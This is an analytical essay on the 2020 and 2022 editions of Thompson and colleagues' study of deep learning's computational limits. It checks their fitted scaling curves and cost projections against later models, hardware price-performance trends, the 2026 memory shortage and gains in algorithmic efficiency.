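The two curves differ in how much more compute each gain in performance requires. Performance (one divided by the error rate) is 8.7 at an error of 11.5 percent, 20 at 5 percent and 100 at 1 percent. In the exponential version, each unit of performance multiplies compute by the same factor, which is about 14 for ImageNet. Going from 8.7 to 20 takes 11.3 units, which multiplies compute by about 10¹³. Going from 20 to 100 takes another 80 units, which multiplies it by a further factor of about 10⁹².

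Under the power law, a given percentage improvement in performance always multiplies compute by the same factor. A one-unit gain is a smaller percentage when performance is higher, so it multiplies compute by less. With an exponent of 14, going from 8.7 to 9.7 multiplies compute by between four and five, and going from 19 to 20 doubles it.

The two curves are hard to tell apart near the existing results, where both pass through the same points. None of the models had a performance above 8.7, and a 5 percent error rate means a performance of 20. The data contain almost no information about which curve is right that far out, where their predictions differ by a factor of 10⁸.

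The study's supplement includes another curve for computation per pass, in which the error rate itself falls by about six percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. The study made no projection from this curve, but by its slope, getting from 11.5 to 5 percent error would take only about 12 times the computation. The curve can't hold for long, since it soon reaches an error rate below zero, and it fitted the data somewhat less well than the power law (it explained 36 percent of the variance, compared with 43). Still, its much lower estimate is a reason not to treat either column of the table as a range of likely outcomes.

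The projected costs also vary more across benchmarks than the study's summary suggests. Under the power law, reducing the SQuAD error to 2 percent would cost about $10 million, ten times the study's estimate for the best ImageNet model of 2020. A large company could have paid that without much trouble. For object detection, named-entity recognition and translation, the projected costs are impossibly high on either curve.

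### What the authors predicted

Thompson and colleagues offered their projections, such as $100 billion for an image classifier, as "a scale for the efficiency improvements that would be needed". Directly below the table, they wrote that they "do not anticipate" that anyone will reach these computing requirements, because the costs "would be prohibitive" and because researchers were putting enormous effort into making models scale better. Read as an efficiency target, the figure of 10⁵ for ImageNet means that better chips, better algorithms and any other savings would together have to make training 100,000 times more efficient for a 5 percent error rate to cost what the best model cost in 2020.

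Thompson and colleagues then made what they called a stronger statement, that "along current trends" deep learning will not be able to reach these benchmarks. In a research brief for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, they called reaching them "impossible", again if current trends continue. In both versions, the field must either find ways to improve performance without more computing power or see performance "stagnate" as computing becomes the constraint.

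Limited computing power had held back neural networks before, according to the 2020 study. Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first neural networks, wrote in 1960 that adding connections soon made the load on a digital computer excessive. By 1969 researchers knew that networks with more layers could get around some of the known limitations, but they abandoned much of the work because no computer was powerful enough. Over the following decades, hardware improved about 50,000-fold, and the size of neural networks grew in proportion.

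The study reviewed several ways to reduce deep learning's computing needs and judged that none had yet reduced them enough. Techniques for compressing a network cut computation by a factor of two in one recent example and eight in another, but many of them reduced only the computation needed to run the finished model, not to train it. Automated searches for more efficient network designs often worked but used a lot of computing themselves. Specialised chips faced diminishing returns, and alternatives such as optical and quantum computing had yet to displace them. The study also suggested moving to other kinds of machine learning, including systems that build in expert knowledge. Its reasons for long-run optimism included the measured exponents, which were far above the theoretical minimum of four, and the rapid improvement of algorithms in the past.

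Error rates alone can hardly test a forecast that assumes current trends continue, because the forecast is consistent with both a slowdown and progress through better methods. Two of the study's claims are easier to check. The first is its exponent, from which one can calculate how much compute later models should have needed for a given improvement if methods stayed the same. The second is the conclusion's prediction that computational limits "will soon be constraining for a range of applications", although it doesn't specify how soon.

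### The *IEEE Spectrum* article

The $100 billion figure became widely known through *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, an article that the same four authors published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in October 2021, with the subtitle *The Cost of Improvement is Becoming Unsustainable*. The 2020 paper had given the cost as a power of ten in a table with dozens of others. According to the article, "Training such a model would cost US $100 billion" and would emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. It described the results for a 1 percent error rate as "considerably worse". The comparison with New York matches the 2020 table, which gives emissions of 10¹⁰ pounds of carbon dioxide, or about 4.5 million tonnes.

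The article also projected that the best ImageNet systems would reach 5 percent error by 2025 if recent progress continued, according to *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022), a survey of over 200 papers on more efficient training methods. OpenAI's growth rate would have supplied the compute at roughly that time, since five years of tenfold annual growth is a factor of 100,000. Like the 2020 paper, the article described what the trend would require. It concluded that researchers would have to find ways to improve performance without such an increase in computing, and that progress would languish if they did not.

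Readers often saw the number without that conclusion. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) quotes the sentence about $100 billion and New York as an example of a "worrisome" extrapolation from overestimated emissions. David Patterson used a longer extract in a later talk, under the heading "Malthusian Predictions about ML Training" (slides in Patterson, 2023). Neither extract includes the authors' statement that they didn't expect anybody to meet these requirements. Two of the four researchers who discussed the article for AIhub (2021), a website about AI research, called it misleading.

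A later comparison with New York used a different error rate. Using estimates from 2022, Manso said in remarks on the Computing Community Consortium's blog (2024) that a model with a 3 percent error rate might emit as much as the city does in a month.

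## How well the fitted curves predicted later results

Thompson and colleagues revised their study in July 2022, so readers can check the first edition's curves against newer models. Between the two editions, which were two years apart, the best ImageNet error fell from 11.5 to 9.0 percent, a record set by Google's image model CoCa. The estimated cost of reaching 5 percent fell from $100 billion to $1 billion.

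### What changed between the editions

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers collected | 1,058 | 1,527 |
| ImageNet models in the hardware-burden regression | 13 | 104 |
| Exponent for hardware burden | about 14 | 10.8 |
| 95 percent interval for that exponent | roughly 8 to 50 | 9.5 to 12.3 |
| Best error at the time | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Further increase in compute needed for 5 percent | about 100,000-fold | 567-fold |
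| Total compute for 5 percent | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Cost of 5 percent | $100 billion | $1 billion |

The larger sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because about two thirds of the points behind the new exponent use estimated hardware burdens. Only 36 ImageNet models had enough detail to calculate the hardware burden directly. For nearly 70 others, Thompson and colleagues counted the operations used in training and converted those counts into hardware burden with a second regression. They based that regression on the 11 models that had both figures, and it fitted well, explaining 84 percent of the variation.

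The revision also replaced the other measure of compute. The 2020 exponent of 9 was based on the operations in a single pass through the network. The new measure, network operations, counts the operations in all of training, including pre-training on a larger general dataset and fine-tuning for the task. Its exponent is about 12, so halving the error takes roughly 5,000 times the compute. The change of measure is probably not the main reason for the rise from 9 to 12, because the revised study also gets about 12 in a comparison that still uses operations per pass. Both new ImageNet exponents fall within the first edition's wide intervals.

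The projected cost of reaching a 5 percent error rate fell between the 2020 and 2022 editions because the fitted curve changed. The 2022 curve reaches 11.5 percent at about 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the 2020 estimate, and its lower exponent reduces the further increase in computation needed to reach 5 percent from 116,000-fold to about 8,000-fold. Together these changes reduce the total computation by a factor of about 140. Hardware prices didn't contribute, since both editions imply roughly 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. The better starting point, 9 percent instead of 11.5, helps explain why the remaining increase fell to 567-fold. It doesn't affect the total, because on a fixed curve a 5 percent error rate requires the same computation whatever error rate the field has already reached.

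The exponential curve, which Thompson and colleagues still considered plausible, gives a far higher cost than the power law. On that curve, the revision lowered the estimated cost of reaching 5 percent error from $10¹⁹ to $10¹⁴, or $100 trillion, still several times the GDP of the United States. The revised abstract repeats the warning that progress along current lines is becoming unsustainable, although several technology companies could have paid the revised power-law estimate.

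### Testing the ImageNet curve on later models

Each edition has rows labelled "Today" with the compute and cost that the fitted curves give for the best model of its day. Comparing these rows therefore does not show what any model actually used. In the 2022 edition, the power-law equation gives about 10²³ FLOP at 9.0 percent error, which matches the power-law row, but the exponential row lists 10²⁴ for the same error rate. A measured value would be the same in both rows. The 2020 figures for MS COCO, an object-detection benchmark, also differ between the two curves.

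A proper test needs the hardware that developers used. If methods had stayed the same, going from 11.5 to 9.0 percent would take about 31 times the compute at an exponent of 14, or 9 times at an exponent of 9. The baseline is Noisy Student's six-day run on Google's TPU v3 chips. Its successor, Meta Pseudo Labels, used the same number of chips for 11 days, according to the revised study. CoCa's developers reported about five days on 2,048 of the newer TPU v4 chips. Multiplying by Google's rated speeds for the two chips (123 and 275 trillion operations per second) gives:

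| Model | Error | Chips and time | Hardware burden | Compared with Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student (2019) | 11.6% | 1,024 TPU v3, 6 days | 6.5 × 10²² FLOP | 1 |
| Meta Pseudo Labels (2020) | 9.8% | 1,024 TPU v3, 11 days | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.8 |
| CoCa (2022) | 9.0% | 2,048 TPU v4, 5 days | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.7 |

CoCa therefore used a little under four times the compute, less than half of what the lower exponent implies and about an eighth of what the higher one implies. Meta Pseudo Labels used less than twice the compute, while the first curve implies between four and ten times the compute for its error rate.

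These are only a few models, and the first edition's fit was very loose. Judging by its published residuals, a typical model's compute was off the line by a factor of about 35, so the comparison can't rule out an exponent of 14. It does show that the field's next two percentage points took much less compute than the curve suggested. Methods and data had changed. CoCa learned from several billion images with captions or labels, and Noisy Student from ImageNet and about 300 million unlabelled images.

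### Object detection and the text benchmarks

The curves for the other benchmarks changed more, and not always downwards:

| Benchmark | Target error | Exponent, 2020 | Exponent, 2022 | Cost, 2020 | Cost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 30% | about 45 | 16 | $10¹⁵ | $10⁶ |
| CoNLL 2003 | 2% | about 59 | 37 | $10³⁵ | $10²² |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2% | 7.7 | 10.5 | $10⁷ | $10¹² |

For object detection, the estimated cost of one and the same target fell by a factor of a billion in two years. The first curve had failed badly by then. The best error on COCO was 46.7 percent in 2020 and 38.7 percent in the revised table. At an exponent of 45, that improvement takes about 4,700 times the compute and puts the cost of the best detector of 2022 at roughly $5 billion. The revised curve puts it at about $100,000. (The table's 38.7 percent may be a slip, because the score of 63.3 that the study lists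 for the leading detector corresponds to an error of 36.7 percent. That would make the first curve's estimate ten times worse.)

Sampling error does not account for a change this large. The 2020 test statistics imply a 95 percent interval of about 29 to 105 for the COCO exponent, and the 2022 interval is 13 to 21. Thompson and colleagues do not explain the change. One possible cause is the treatment of pre-training. Detectors usually start from a network already trained to classify images, and the 2020 formula did not account separately for that training. The new regression also uses fewer detectors, 20 instead of 33, and seven of the 20 have a hardware burden converted with the formula derived from ImageNet.

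The increase for SQuAD, the question-answering test, comes mostly from a stricter definition of error. The first edition used a score that gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The revision counts only exact matches, which raises the best error from 4.6 to 9.4 percent, so it has much further to fall to reach 2 percent. The text regressions still use only 12 models each. For CoNLL, the test of finding names in text, the interval for the exponent runs from 20 to 200. Thompson and colleagues dropped translation because the models varied too little in compute to give a reliable slope.

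Later detectors suggest that the revised COCO curve may be too optimistic. Co-DETR scored 66.0 in 2023, an error of 34 percent, with a much smaller network than its rivals, according to its developers. On the revised curve, reducing the error from 34 to 30 percent would take about seven times the compute, and the whole project would cost between $1 million and $10 million. If that were right, any large laboratory could have paid for it out of an ordinary research budget.

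### The 5 percent expected for 2025

Thompson and colleagues hedged their *IEEE Spectrum* projection of 5 percent error by 2025. As quoted by Mind Matters (2021), a website covering AI, they wrote that the gains of recent years "might suggest" such a figure. To reach 5 percent from 11.5 percent in 2020, the error would have to fall by about 15 percent a year, which would put it at 8.2 percent by 2022. CoCa, at 9.0 percent, was already slightly behind that pace.

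Progress then slowed. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), a paper by Google researchers, reported an accuracy of 91.1 percent, 0.1 percentage points above the previous best. OmniVec, a system trained on several kinds of data, had a claimed accuracy of 92.4 percent later that year, an error of 7.6 percent. No published result appears to have reached an error of 5 percent in 2025 or since.

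The record does not suggest that money caused this slowdown, although it looks like the one the study warned about. CoCa's training run would have cost around $2 million at the study's prices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Under the revised power law, spending $100 million would have reduced the ImageNet error to about 6 percent. Developers chose to spend such sums on language models instead, and errors in ImageNet's labels had made further gains on it less informative.

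The upper end of the ImageNet curve therefore remains untested. Nobody is known to have trained an image classifier with 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and extrapolating from smaller models can't show whether the error falls as the power law predicts at that scale.

### Branwen's criticism

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who follows research on scaling, objected to the method within days of the first edition. He was astonished that a study of how performance depends on compute relied on scattered results from the literature and left out the controlled experiments on the same question. In such experiments, researchers train one kind of network at many sizes, or on different amounts of data, and keep everything else as constant as they can.

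The complaint about missing citations was correct. The 2020 version of the paper by Thompson and colleagues cites neither *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness and colleagues, 2017) nor *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). The 2022 revision compares the study with 13 others, including both of these. In the forum thread *“The Computational Limits of Deep Learning” by Neil C. Thompson*, a commenter later accused Branwen of not having read the paper, because several of the works he named were in its tables. Branwen replied that he had written his criticism in July 2020 and that the tables came from the 2022 revision, and the commenter apologised.

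Pooling unlike papers is the more serious problem, because two models in the regression may differ in design, training data and the skill of their developers as well as in compute. The blogger blumx116, who reviewed the study in August 2020 and agreed with its general thesis, thought the data might be too sparse to be useful. In one plot for a text benchmark, performance fell as compute increased among the models with little compute, and almost all of the upward trend came from three outliers.

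Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate. When Thompson and colleagues included the year of publication in their 2022 ImageNet regression, the exponent rose from 12.1 to 15.5, evidently because the simpler regression had attributed to compute some of the improvement that came from better methods. In the first edition, the same adjustment had left the slope unchanged.

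However, the controlled experiments do not all imply lower computing costs. Hestness and colleagues tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and found that error fell as a power of training data size, with exponents from about 0.07 to 0.35. If compute grows as the square of the data, as Thompson and colleagues assume, these correspond to compute exponents of about 6 to 29. The revised figures for ImageNet, COCO and SQuAD fall within that range.

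Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of language models, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the word that comes next. The loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Expressed as in the 2020 study, with compute as a function of performance, the exponent is 20, so halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Required compute therefore rises more steeply on Kaplan's curve than on the one behind the $100 billion figure, but few people read Kaplan's curve as a forecast that progress would stop. The two exponents are hard to compare because a small reduction in loss can accompany a large gain in what a model can do.

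### Innovation, and scaling up versus scaling down

Thompson and colleagues made two main arguments in reply. The first is that a controlled experiment covers only the designs the experimenters try. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, studied only language models trained with one optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). A study of the whole field also captures other researchers' better ideas.

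Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any additional compute on larger networks. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase the amount of training text as fast as the size of the network. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion and had used about the same compute. Kaplan's controlled experiments had missed this improvement, which required no extra compute. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), a set of rough projections, soon carried a note that its scaling analysis did not account for Chinchilla.

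A controlled curve still measures how much a developer gains by using more compute with today's methods, which the pooled regression can't do. The pooled curve includes innovation only in whatever proportion it accompanied rising compute in the past. If that proportion changes, so does the exponent, which may be part of what happened between 2020 and 2022.

The second argument concerns the common practice of shrinking a good network and fitting a line to the results. Thompson and colleagues point out that the line can be steep merely because the small versions are bad. They give the example of a leading model that would become useless with one fewer training operation. It would appear to scale very well, although adding compute might not improve it at all.

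Thompson and colleagues examine NASNet, a family of image networks with a measured exponent of 5.3, far better than the field's 12. If that trend held, a NASNet trained with as much compute as one of the largest vision models would have had an error of 6.85 percent, more than two points better than the actual record. Since no such NASNet existed, they infer that the family does not scale that well. Their argument would be stronger if somebody had trained a NASNet of that size and found that it fell short.

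EfficientNet, another family of image networks, provides better support for the pooled estimate for image classification. A controlled comparison within the family gave an exponent of 12.3, almost identical to the 12.2 for the field as a whole. EfficientNet was at or near the best available performance at most levels of compute, so weak small versions are unlikely to distort its curve.

For language models, the objection to scaling down is much weaker, because developers later tested the curves by scaling up. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 followed Kaplan's power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations, which was the comparison blumx116 had asked for. OpenAI later said it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The pooled curves have no comparable support, and their COCO exponent did not hold for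 two years.

### Language models and the fourth-power argument

The revision restates the theoretical argument that compute must grow at least as the fourth power of performance. It replaces O, the notation for an upper bound, with Ω, the notation for a lower bound, and extends the result to the kind of loss that language models use. Mind Matters reported this minimum as a rule that a tenfold improvement takes 10,000 times the computing power. At the revised ImageNet exponent of 10.8, the same improvement would take about 60 billion times as much.

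The argument assumes that a network has more parameters than training examples, and that the two have to grow together. Large language models have fewer parameters than training examples. GPT-3's compute and its 175 billion parameters imply that it trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 for each parameter. Even CoCa, the revision's example of a network with more parameters than data, had about two billion parameters and several billion training images, so it fits that description only if the images outside ImageNet are ignored.

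The second condition still holds, but for a different reason. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should increase in equal proportion as the compute budget grows, so compute still grows as the square of the data.

The remaining step of the argument is that error falls at best as one over the square root of the data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss of their language models as

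loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 1.69 is a floor that no amount of training removes, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The last term falls more slowly than the square-root rule allows at best, since its exponent is 0.28 and not 0.5. When parameters and tokens grow together, the part of the loss above the floor falls roughly as compute to the power 0.15, which corresponds to a scaling exponent between six and seven.

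The fourth-power bound is compatible with the data on language models, although its surplus-parameter explanation does not fit them. Their measured exponent is higher than the theoretical minimum of four but lower than the pooled estimates for images. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the compute. For a model like Chinchilla, most of the loss is the floor, so 90 times the compute would lower the total only from about 1.94 to 1.81.

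## The assumption that hardware would stop getting cheaper

Premise 2 of the cost argument is that compute will not get cheaper fast enough to offset the steep curves. People often discuss this premise in terms of Moore's law, which is about the number of transistors (the tiny switches a chip computes with) that fit on a chip, rather than the price of compute. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that this number would grow exponentially. It went on to double about every two years, according to MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*.

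For decades the distinction hardly mattered. Smaller transistors switched faster and used less power, so engineers could fit more of them on a chip without overheating it (Dennard scaling). Speed, energy per operation and cost per operation all improved as the transistor count rose. When these no longer improve together, the cost argument depends on price-performance, the computation that a dollar of hardware provides. A chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much is an engineering advance, but it doesn't make a training run cheaper.

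### The case for a slowdown

Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, reported that the performance per dollar of general-purpose chips had improved by 48 percent a year between 2000 and 2004, but by less than 10 percent a year since 2008. They feared that the slowdown would reinforce itself. If each generation of chips is only slightly better than the last, customers wait longer to replace their computers, and manufacturers have less sales revenue to develop the next generation. A new chip factory already cost $7 billion. Of 25 companies making the most advanced chips around 2000, only three were still trying to keep up.

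However, they expected computing to split into a "fast lane" of applications with their own specialised chips and a "slow lane" stuck with general-purpose ones, and deep learning was their main example of the fast lane. Neural networks need a huge number of simple, predictable calculations that a chip can do in parallel. Nvidia's P100 graphics chip of 2016 ran at about a third of the clock speed of an Intel server processor, but did over 100 times as many calculations at once. According to Nvidia, graphics chips were more than 35 times faster than general-purpose ones on the AlexNet neural network. Google claimed that its first in-house AI chip had gained the equivalent of seven years of Moore's law.

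Switching to specialised chips gives only a one-time gain. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argued more generally in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* that transistors could not get much smaller, so further gains would have to come from software, algorithms and chip design. They expected these gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

In their *IEEE Spectrum* article, Thompson and colleagues noted that NASNet-A, a 2018 image network, had half of AlexNet's error rate but used over 1,000 times as much computing. They attributed only a sixfold increase to better hardware, and the rest to using more processors or running them for longer.

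(Neil Thompson is an author of all three works, so they are closer to one person's view of hardware than to three independent ones.)

The sixfold and thousandfold factors multiply, so they should be compared on a logarithmic scale, where sixfold is 26 percent of the way to a thousandfold. A sixfold improvement over the six years from 2012 to 2018 also amounts to about 35 percent a year, far above the rate that Thompson and Spanuth gave for general-purpose chips. Yet the 2020 projections left out any further improvement, because their costs for every future model were based on the hardware of the day.

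### A chip of 2020 and a chip of 2025

Nvidia's V100 was the standard AI chip when Thompson and colleagues were writing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the V100 made up more than 90 percent of the installed performance in its data between 2019 and 2021. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives prices for the V100 and Nvidia's B200 relative to their rated speeds in 16-bit arithmetic. The last two rows below assume that a chip works for four years at 30 percent utilisation.

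| | V100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $11,500 | $40,000 |
| Rated speed, operations per second | 125 trillion | 2,250 trillion |
| Price per trillion operations per second | $92 | $18 |
| Operations per dollar over four years | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chip cost of GPT-3's training compute | $750,000 | $145,000 |

A dollar therefore bought about five times as much computation in 2025. The GPT-3 figures are far below the $4.6 million given earlier because they cover only the chips, while a rental price also covers servers, networks, buildings, electricity and the owner's profit.

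Estimates of the trend depend on which chips and years are measured. Zheng and colleagues fitted a line to Epoch AI's hardware data and found that the price of 16-bit computing fell by 30 percent a year, so a dollar bought 43 percent more each year. In its work on training times, Epoch AI uses a longer-run estimate of 35 percent, with a range of 25 to 47. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar rose by about 32 percent a year.

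The newest estimate, also from Epoch AI, covers the chips that companies bought from 2023 through 2025, weighted by spending on each. Performance per dollar rose by 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

These rates are within the range the early forecasters allowed for. Carey assumed in 2018 that compute per dollar would grow by between 21 and 78 percent a year, and Lohn and Musser tried 19 and 41 percent. Hardware prices therefore don't explain any error in their dates for the end of the trend.

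The same data contain some evidence of diminishing returns. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300, a Blackwell chip of 2025, gives 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, but only about 3.6 times as much as the A100 of 2020. By these estimates, performance per dollar grew roughly tenfold in the first four years (nearly 80 percent a year) and by about 29 percent a year in the next five. Gains in energy efficiency slowed too. Zheng and colleagues calculate that a trillion 16-bit operations took 14.1 joules on the P100, 1.28 on the A100 and 0.44 on the B200. Efficiency therefore improved elevenfold in the first four years and threefold in the next four.

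Chip prices also depend on the seller's margin. Companies buying Nvidia's H100 in early 2023 got only about 27 percent more performance per dollar than those buying the older A100. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e provides two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, largely because Google designs the chip itself and pays close to production cost. An outside customer would pay more, but the gap suggests that competition could lower prices even if the technology did not improve.

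### Where the gains came from

One source of improvement is less precise arithmetic. A chip can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and fewer bits mean smaller circuits and less data to move. Neural networks still work surprisingly well with less precise numbers. According to Pilz and colleagues, AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and partly on to 8-bit ones, between 2019 and 2025.

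Zheng and colleagues measured the effect by recalculating each chip's price per operation at the lowest precision its specialised units support. That price fell by 41 percent a year instead of 30, so compute per dollar grew by 69 percent a year. About a third of that growth (again on a logarithmic scale) comes from lower precision. A developer benefits only if the model still trains properly with such coarse numbers, and precision can't be halved many more times once it reaches 4 bits. Epoch AI's 49 percent mostly leaves this effect out because it is based on a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits, so doubling speed by halving precision doesn't change the result.

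Specialised units such as tensor cores are another source. Nvidia introduced tensor cores, which only multiply blocks of numbers, with the V100 in 2017. They probably explain much of the big jump between the P100 and the A100. They probably also explain why Zheng and colleagues' fitted line is steeper than the price decline of about 21 percent a year implied by their V100 and B200 prices alone. As Thompson and Spanuth's argument implies, a designer can switch to specialised units only once.

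The rest is harder to divide among causes. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the 36 percent annual growth in 16-bit speed to rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialised for AI, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Moore's law in the strict sense clearly still contributed something. But chips also became more expensive. The GB300 is about 200 times as powerful as the P100 and costs 5.5 times as much after inflation.

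Memory bandwidth improved much less than arithmetic speed. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists maximum ratings for each generation, which imply that a Blackwell chip can move about eight times as much data per second as a V100. The B200, a Blackwell chip, computes 18 times as fast as the V100 and costs 3.5 times as much. So a dollar buys over five times the arithmetic but only about 2.3 times the memory bandwidth.

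This matters more for inference than for training. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. In training, the chip processes many tokens at once and can do far more arithmetic with each number it fetches. The price of arithmetic is therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of training, but it tends to understate the cost of inference.

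### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Epoch AI has also split up the growth in training compute since 2018, using models that were among the ten largest at their release:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |

Together, these three factors account for somewhat less than the measured growth of 4.2-fold a year, because developers do not disclose all three figures for every model. Chips may also have spent less time idle, but usable data on this exist for only 22 models.

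The share of growth due to faster chips is almost identical to the 26 percent implied by the sixfold estimate for AlexNet and NASNet-A. Thompson and colleagues were right about where the compute was coming from, and the proportions hardly changed afterwards. Cheaper compute accounts for a smaller share, because faster chips cost more. Price-performance improved by 35 percent a year, which explains about a fifth of the growth. The remaining factor of about three a year had to come from larger budgets.

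The largest machines also improved through both more chips and faster chips. In January 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government supercomputer with 27,648 V100s. By March 2025 it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 newer Nvidia chips. According to Pilz and colleagues, Colossus had over 50 times Summit's performance, which works out at about seven times as many chips, each about eight times as fast.

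Longer training runs can't keep contributing a third of the growth in compute. Chips and methods improve while a run is in progress, so beyond a certain length a developer would do better to start later and use the improvements. Epoch AI estimates that length at about nine months and expects frontier language models to reach it around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would have to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

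### The memory shortage of 2026

Chips can be added only as fast as manufacturers can make them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025 was advanced packaging, the process that joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that does most of this work, expanded its capacity, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the scarce part instead. All three major HBM suppliers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three.

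HBM has also become more expensive. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte rose 35 percent between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory got cheaper. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, estimates that contract prices for ordinary memory then rose about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, as manufacturers moved production to HBM and server memory. It projects little new factory capacity before 2027 or 2028.

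Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 percent of an AI chip's component costs in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. The scenario analysis gives a share of 40 to 50 percent. Part of the increase is due to chips having more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the earlier H200.

Rising memory prices affect chip prices less than these shares suggest. The four main US chip designers spent about $52 billion on components in 2025, including roughly $32 billion on HBM. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year, according to Epoch AI's quarterly figures. HBM therefore made up around a sixth of what buyers paid, and most of the rest was margin. If HBM doubled in price and sellers passed on exactly the extra cost, chips would cost about 16 percent more, which would cancel half a year of progress at the 35 percent rate.

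The shortage itself is the bigger problem, because even a company with unlimited money can't buy memory that hasn't been made. It is closer to the "technical" limit that Intel's Naveen Rao described in 2019 than to Pesenti's limit on budgets. The shortage is also too recent to appear in the price-performance figures, which stop at the end of 2025.

### What cheaper hardware does to the $100 billion

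Hardware kept getting cheaper, so pricing a future model on 2020 chips overstated its cost. If computing power per dollar grew 35 to 49 percent a year, the 2020 study's $100 billion model would have cost between $14 billion and $22 billion by 2025, even with no improvement in methods.

The premise was only that hardware would not get cheaper fast enough, and that was correct. Training compute grew more than fourfold a year, and no estimate of the improvement in price-performance comes close. At the estimated rates of improvement, hardware alone would take 29 to 38 years to deliver the 100,000-fold gain that the 2020 study's ImageNet target required. The 2022 edition's estimate of $1 billion is a much easier target, since three years of ordinary hardware progress would have cut it to between $300 million and $400 million.

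## Algorithmic efficiency and how the projections treated it

Hardware improvements alone would have taken roughly three to four decades to make training 100,000 times cheaper. The projections of 2020 therefore depend heavily on premise 3, that better methods will not close the gap. A better method can be a new network design, a better training procedure, or a better split of the compute budget between parameters and data. Researchers compare these methods by how much compute each one saves. A new method that reaches the same accuracy as an old one with half the operations is twice as efficient.

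Researchers have to estimate the algorithmic efficiency of neural network training from past results. Nobody can derive it mathematically, the way a computer scientist can prove how the number of steps needed to sort a list grows with the list's length.

### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy with less compute

The most direct way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to fix a level of performance and track the compute needed to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this with AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, which was 79.1 percent when the network got five guesses per image. They compared AlexNet with 15 later networks, most of which they retrained from public code, and counted each network's training operations only until it matched AlexNet's accuracy.

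Training compute is the number of operations per image, times the number of images, times the number of passes through the data. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network, took four passes at 0.39 billion. That is about 22 times fewer passes and half the operations per image, or 44 times less compute in total. GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, needed 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet but only eight passes, so it still used 4.3 times less compute.

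The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

The 44-fold figure is sensitive to how the gain was measured. AlexNet had reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the size of the training adjustments shrank during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four. They counted only the final training run, so the total excludes the compute for the automated search that partly produced EfficientNet's design.

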